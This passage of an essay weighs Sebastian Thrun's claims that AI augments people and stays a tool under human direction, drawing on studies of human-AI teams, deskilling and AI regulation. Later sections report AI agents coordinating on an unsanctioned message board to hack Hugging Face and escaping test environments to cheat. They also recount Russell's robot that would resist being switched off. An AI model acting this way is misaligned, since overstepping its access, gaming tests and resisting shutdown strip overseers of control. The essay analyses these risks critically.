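The amateurs were skilled at managing their programs, knowing which positions to examine more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. But chess programs kept improving, and they now play so far above any human that a human partner can correct little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly every game is a draw. Human-machine teams were the strongest players for a while, after computers caught up with the champion and before they far surpassed every human.

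Thrun and Kasparov make slightly different claims, and the difference matters beyond chess. Thrun uses "stronger" to mean augmentation, where a person does better with a machine than without it. Researchers use *synergy* to mean that a team does better than either the person or the machine would alone. Kasparov's amateurs had both, while a modern player with a chess program has plenty of augmentation but almost no synergy.

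In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments covering very different tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone, so it would have been better on average to leave the task to the stronger partner.

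For example, suppose a program answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person alone would get 80. When they work together, the person overrules the program 15 times, 5 times when it is wrong and 10 times when it is right. Together they get 85 correct answers, which is better than the person alone but worse than the program alone. The person would improve on the program only by overruling it more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which is hard for someone less accurate than the program.

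The experiments fit this explanation. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI when the AI was better. On decisions, such as diagnoses and forecasts, teams did worse than the better of the two alone. They did significantly better at creating content, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. By the same logic, that should have increased the gain over people working alone and reduced the number of tasks where a team beats both the person and the AI.

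Doctors may gain little from access to an AI that diagnoses better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 50 doctors worked through a set of difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those with the usual references scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

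The evidence on creative work is more favorable to Thrun's view. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This result is a modest version of the new-product scenario Thrun described at TED. The study doesn't show what the AI would have produced on its own.

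### Deskilling and the spelling checker

An interviewer for Swiss Life suggested to Thrun that convenient technologies gradually erode our skills and may leave us with a less full life. Thrun answered that he had to learn spelling as a child, and now his email program corrects it. He said the machine had made up for a personal deficiency and "empowered me to be a more competent and professional human being". He said the same of self-driving cars and antilock brakes, and blamed the worry on a "zero-sum mindset".

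Thrun's emails are no doubt better spelled than they were. But the interviewer had asked about ability without the tool, and Thrun answered about performance with it. Spelling is also about the easiest case he could have picked, because a spell checker is nearly always available, its mistakes do little harm, and by his own account Thrun had little skill to lose.

Colonoscopy is a harder case. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

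In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of examinations without AI and 25.3 percent with it. The doctors had done better before they had AI, but looking only at the later period would suggest that AI was helping.

Because this was not a randomized experiment, the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centers were also doing more colonoscopies. Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose so much skill. They may instead have become less watchful when the highlighting was off, which would be easier to reverse. Either way, their patients were worse off on the days without AI.

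People who are still learning a skill have a different problem, since they may never acquire it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48 percent more of the practice problems than classmates without one, but scored 17 percent lower in the exam, which they took without it. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers, did far better in practice than the students without a chatbot and about as well in the exam.

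Adult programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library straight afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked by hand. Scores varied with how the programmers used the AI. Those who repeatedly had it debug their code scored lowest, and those who had it write everything also did poorly. Those who asked it to explain things did nearly as well as the unaided group or better.

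Good evidence also supports Thrun's view. The assistant in the customer support study sometimes broke down, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages to see how support agents performed without it. The agents were still more productive than before they had the assistant. The gain was largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, so they had apparently learned from them.

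Go players improved as well, as Schmidt and Thrun had hoped in the Fortune article. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professionals since 1950. The professionals made markedly better decisions after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. They had to play without a computer, so they had good reason to study why its moves worked. A support agent also has to read a suggestion and decide whether to send it, but a student who copies an answer doesn't study or evaluate it.

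Strictly interpreted, Thrun's claim that AI makes people superhuman requires only that they perform better while using it, just as an airplane passenger can cross the Atlantic without being able to swim. In this sense he is largely right, and the loss of skill may be worth accepting, as it was for spelling.

But he also says that AI will complement people rather than replace them. That requires people to contribute something the machine lacks, which is often the ability to notice its mistakes. A dermatologist who can no longer recognize a melanoma can't tell when the program has missed one, and so would add nothing to its diagnosis. So the more Thrun's argument relies on people staying part of the task, the more their unaided ability matters.

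AI tools may also depend on people's ability to work out answers themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noticed that the best support agents followed the AI assistant more over time, even though its suggestions made their conversations slightly worse. The assistant had learned from those agents' examples. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from when customers bring new problems.

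## Does AI remain a tool under human direction?

People who can spot an AI's mistakes also need the power to stop it, and Thrun has never doubted that they will have it. He told Görlach in *Technology, AI and ethics* that AI is a tool like a kitchen knife. He can use a knife to cut vegetables or to harm someone, and "the person decides whether to act ethically". He added that everybody, not just computer scientists, should decide how to use AI.

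In an interview with Swiss Life, Thrun compared AI to a better shovel, with people still doing the digging. The interviewer said that plenty of smart people worry that the shovels may one day be in command. Thrun replied that machines have long exceeded us, since no one can run as fast as a car or shout as far as a phone call reaches. He said that people should stay in charge and that he saw "no reason why this will change at all", except perhaps in Hollywood films. Asked whether robots or their makers and users need ethics, he chose the makers and users.

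A person decides where an ordinary car goes and whom a phone calls. Thrun's own invention, the self-driving car, is a harder case for his comparison of AI to such tools, because it chooses its lane, its speed and when to brake on the way to an address the passenger has picked.

### Having no aims and taking direction

When Thrun calls AI a tool, he claims both that AI has no aims of its own and that people can direct it. Either claim can be true without the other. A good rider can direct a horse, even though the horse has aims of its own. A fire set to clear a field has no aims, but the farmer may still lose control of it.

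Thrun mostly defends the first claim. In his conversation with Anderson, he complained that people confuse what AI does with the threat of a conscious overlord. He said he didn't want to walk into his kitchen and find that the refrigerator had fallen in love with the dishwasher and let his food get warm because he hadn't been nice enough. He added that he wouldn't buy such a product. But AlphaGo won at Go without feelings, and a machine can also be hard to control without them.

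The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered the knife comparison almost directly at Davos in January 2026. The Christian Post quotes him as saying that people decide what to do with a knife, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" whether to cut salad or commit murder. He called AI an agent for this reason. Thrun could reply that somebody still has to give the machine its task.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a version of the objection that this reply doesn't answer. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Money, computing power and access to other machines are also useful for almost any goal. A person can therefore choose a machine's goal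 and still lose control of the steps it takes to reach it, which can't happen with a tool like a shovel that takes no steps of its own.

The self-driving car shows that a machine can choose its own steps and remain under human direction. But it can only steer, accelerate and brake, it always does the same job, and engineers have watched it do that job for millions of miles. An agent that can write programs, send messages and spend money has far more ways to reach a goal, including ways its operator never considered. Thrun's view that AI remains a tool under human direction therefore depends heavily on his belief that AI is specialized.

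### The program that rewrites itself

Anderson raised the problem at TED by imagining a program that can rewrite its own code. It tries a million versions of itself, gives each an intelligence test, keeps the best one and starts again. In his scenario, everything is fine on Thursday evening, but by Friday morning "things have gone crazy".

Thrun called this "a very remote possibility". He said that AlphaGo had done the same thing when it played against itself and learned new rules, and nobody had worried that it would take over the world. Anderson objected that AlphaGo worked in a single domain and that later systems might be broader. He mentioned a computer that had come close to passing a university entrance test. Thrun answered that he didn't want to downplay the chance, but that every success in AI so far was extremely specialized, and a self-driving car couldn't even control a motorcycle.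 He said there had been almost no progress on general AI, which can handle many kinds of problem, and that nobody could ask an AI to invent special relativity or string theory.

AlphaGo is a poor analogy for Anderson's program. Playing against itself made AlphaGo better at Go but not at designing Go programs. If Anderson's program becomes better at programming, each version can produce a better successor than the previous version could, and the gains may compound.

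In 2018 Thrun praised OpenAI's pursuit of general AI as worth trying even with a 5 percent chance of success. About a year later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that general intelligence was still "really far away" and that he did not expect to see machine superiority in his lifetime. His remark about OpenAI implies that a small chance of an enormous benefit justifies a lot of work. The same reasoning justifies some work on preventing an enormous loss, but he treated the low odds of one as a reason to think about other things.

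### Thrun's premises in 2026

The premise that AI is specialized has failed. One language model can now draft a contract, write software and translate text into Italian. Thrun acknowledged to Heuer in 2026 that people had discovered the models' programming ability only "by happenstance". This weakens the case for his earlier confidence. If the builders of a system learn what it can do only after releasing it, their seeing no reason to worry is not very strong evidence that there is none.

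His claim that machines had made no real progress on creativity has also failed, at least in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow.

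The Riemann proof is also a good example of augmentation. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Thrun had hoped for partnerships like this but had expected the human to supply all the creativity. His relativity test is still harder to pass, because Einstein had to work out what the theory should say, whereas Riemann had already stated what needed proving.

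Agents have also acted against their operators' intentions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping from restricted test environments to cheat on tasks. Agents can do this without being conscious, much like Russell's coffee robot, which takes steps its owner never wanted.

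Thrun could still be right that AI will remain a tool under human direction. People decide which systems to build, what access to give them and when to turn them off, and they may go on doing so. But he can no longer support this conclusion by saying that AI is specialized and uncreative, and there are now good reasons to think that human control could fail.

### A crane for the mind

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best current case for a tool-like view of AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the industrial revolution, so they expect AI to bring major changes. Their newsletter of the same name published *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the annotated transcript of a talk Narayanan gave at a machine learning conference in Seoul that year.

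They separate what AI can do from what people let it do. Companies first have to turn a capable model into useful products. Then people adopt the products, and finally organizations reorganize around them, which takes decades. Factory owners at first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory. If AI spreads this way, society has time to decide where AI should have authority.

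Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. The comparison resembles Thrun's steam engine for the mind, but Thrun treats human control as part of what AI is, while Narayanan treats it as a choice that people could get wrong. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, that we could have built autonomous cranes but decided they were too dangerous. He thinks a world in which AI systems own and run companies would be a disaster even if the systems behaved well, and he wants laws and politics to prevent it.

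Narayanan also has evidence that full automation is harder than it looks. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent gets the same result every time, handles small changes and detects its own failures. He concludes that, for now, an agent can be at most two of three things at once: general-purpose, automated and trusted with high stakes. Waymo's cars, for example, are automated and trusted with high stakes, but they are not general-purpose because they only drive.

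This gives employers a practical reason to keep people in charge, though the reason will weaken as agents become more reliable. A person can also be in charge in name only. Narayanan uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a job in which someone takes the blame for an automated system they can't really see into or control. The knife comparison makes this arrangement look fair because a person holding a knife does control it.

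Narayanan's framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, breaks the pattern. He takes this possibility, which Anderson treated as remote, seriously because leading companies say they are working toward it. But he doubts that it would quickly lead to superintelligence. He expects the largest gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and smaller ones in creativity. He also points to limits outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment, for example, may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials however clever its inventor is.

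In the same talk he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries. The Riemann proof makes this look too pessimistic, although it fits his view that AI does best where a computer can check the answer. A small program can confirm 17 million lines of proof. Agents are harder to control because no program can confirm that everything an agent did was what its operator would have wanted.

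The argument from slow adoption explains why AI may take decades to transform the economy, but its bigger gap is that an agent can cause harm before the economy adopts it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal OpenAI systems, so slow adoption by law firms and hospitals would not have stopped them.

### Rules before or after the harm

If AI is just a better shovel, it makes sense to see what people do with it before passing laws. Thrun told Swiss Life that his greatest worry was that society would declare AI a danger too early and destroy its chances through "rash regulation". In 2026 he told Heuer that he was not against regulation, but that it should come "when it's clear what the abuse is". He complained that Europeans talk about risks when they should be starting a Manhattan Project for AI, and he praised the rapid innovation in Ukraine's nearly unregulated drone industry.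 Ukraine is a strange model for peacetime, since a country under invasion has good reasons to accept dangers that other countries would not.

In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell says that companies working toward general AI or superintelligence must first prove that it is safe and benefits people. He admits that defining "safe" exactly is fairly easy for an airplane but hard for AI. This is a problem for his proposal, because a regulator can't enforce a standard that nobody can define.

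Thrun's alternative is liability. Companies like Waymo must pay if their cars kill people, so they have to find out for themselves whether the cars are safe enough. The advantages are that the company knows its product better than any official does, and lawmakers don't have to predict every failure. As proof that liability works, Thrun told Heuer that Waymo had driven 100 million miles and "has never harmed a person".

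Taken literally, Thrun's claim that Waymo's cars have a perfect record is false. In February 2024, one hit a cyclist in San Francisco, causing minor injuries. Waymo's published figures also include injury crashes, though far fewer than human drivers would have over the same distance. Waymo's cars did not necessarily cause these crashes, since other drivers also hit them. The data support Thrun's more important claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

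They provide less evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have about a 30 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, so doing so would be little evidence that a fleet is safer.

Regulation as well as liability kept Waymo careful, because California requires a company to get permits before it carries passengers in driverless cars. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Thrun praised the United States for making air travel about 100 times as safe per mile as driving, and for keeping nuclear energy safe. But regulators approve new aircraft designs and license nuclear reactors before anyone uses them, so his examples of safe innovation are closer to Russell's approach than to his own.

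Liability works well for cars because each crash does limited damage, investigators can usually establish what happened, and the company can afford to pay. It works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the *judgment-proof problem*. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent ten times as much expected damage. Liability would not work at all for human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

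To get around this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The break-in at Hugging Face might be a suitable case. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risks while they still could, though courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would want to inspect a system before covering it, so even an approach based on liability would bring back some advance checks.
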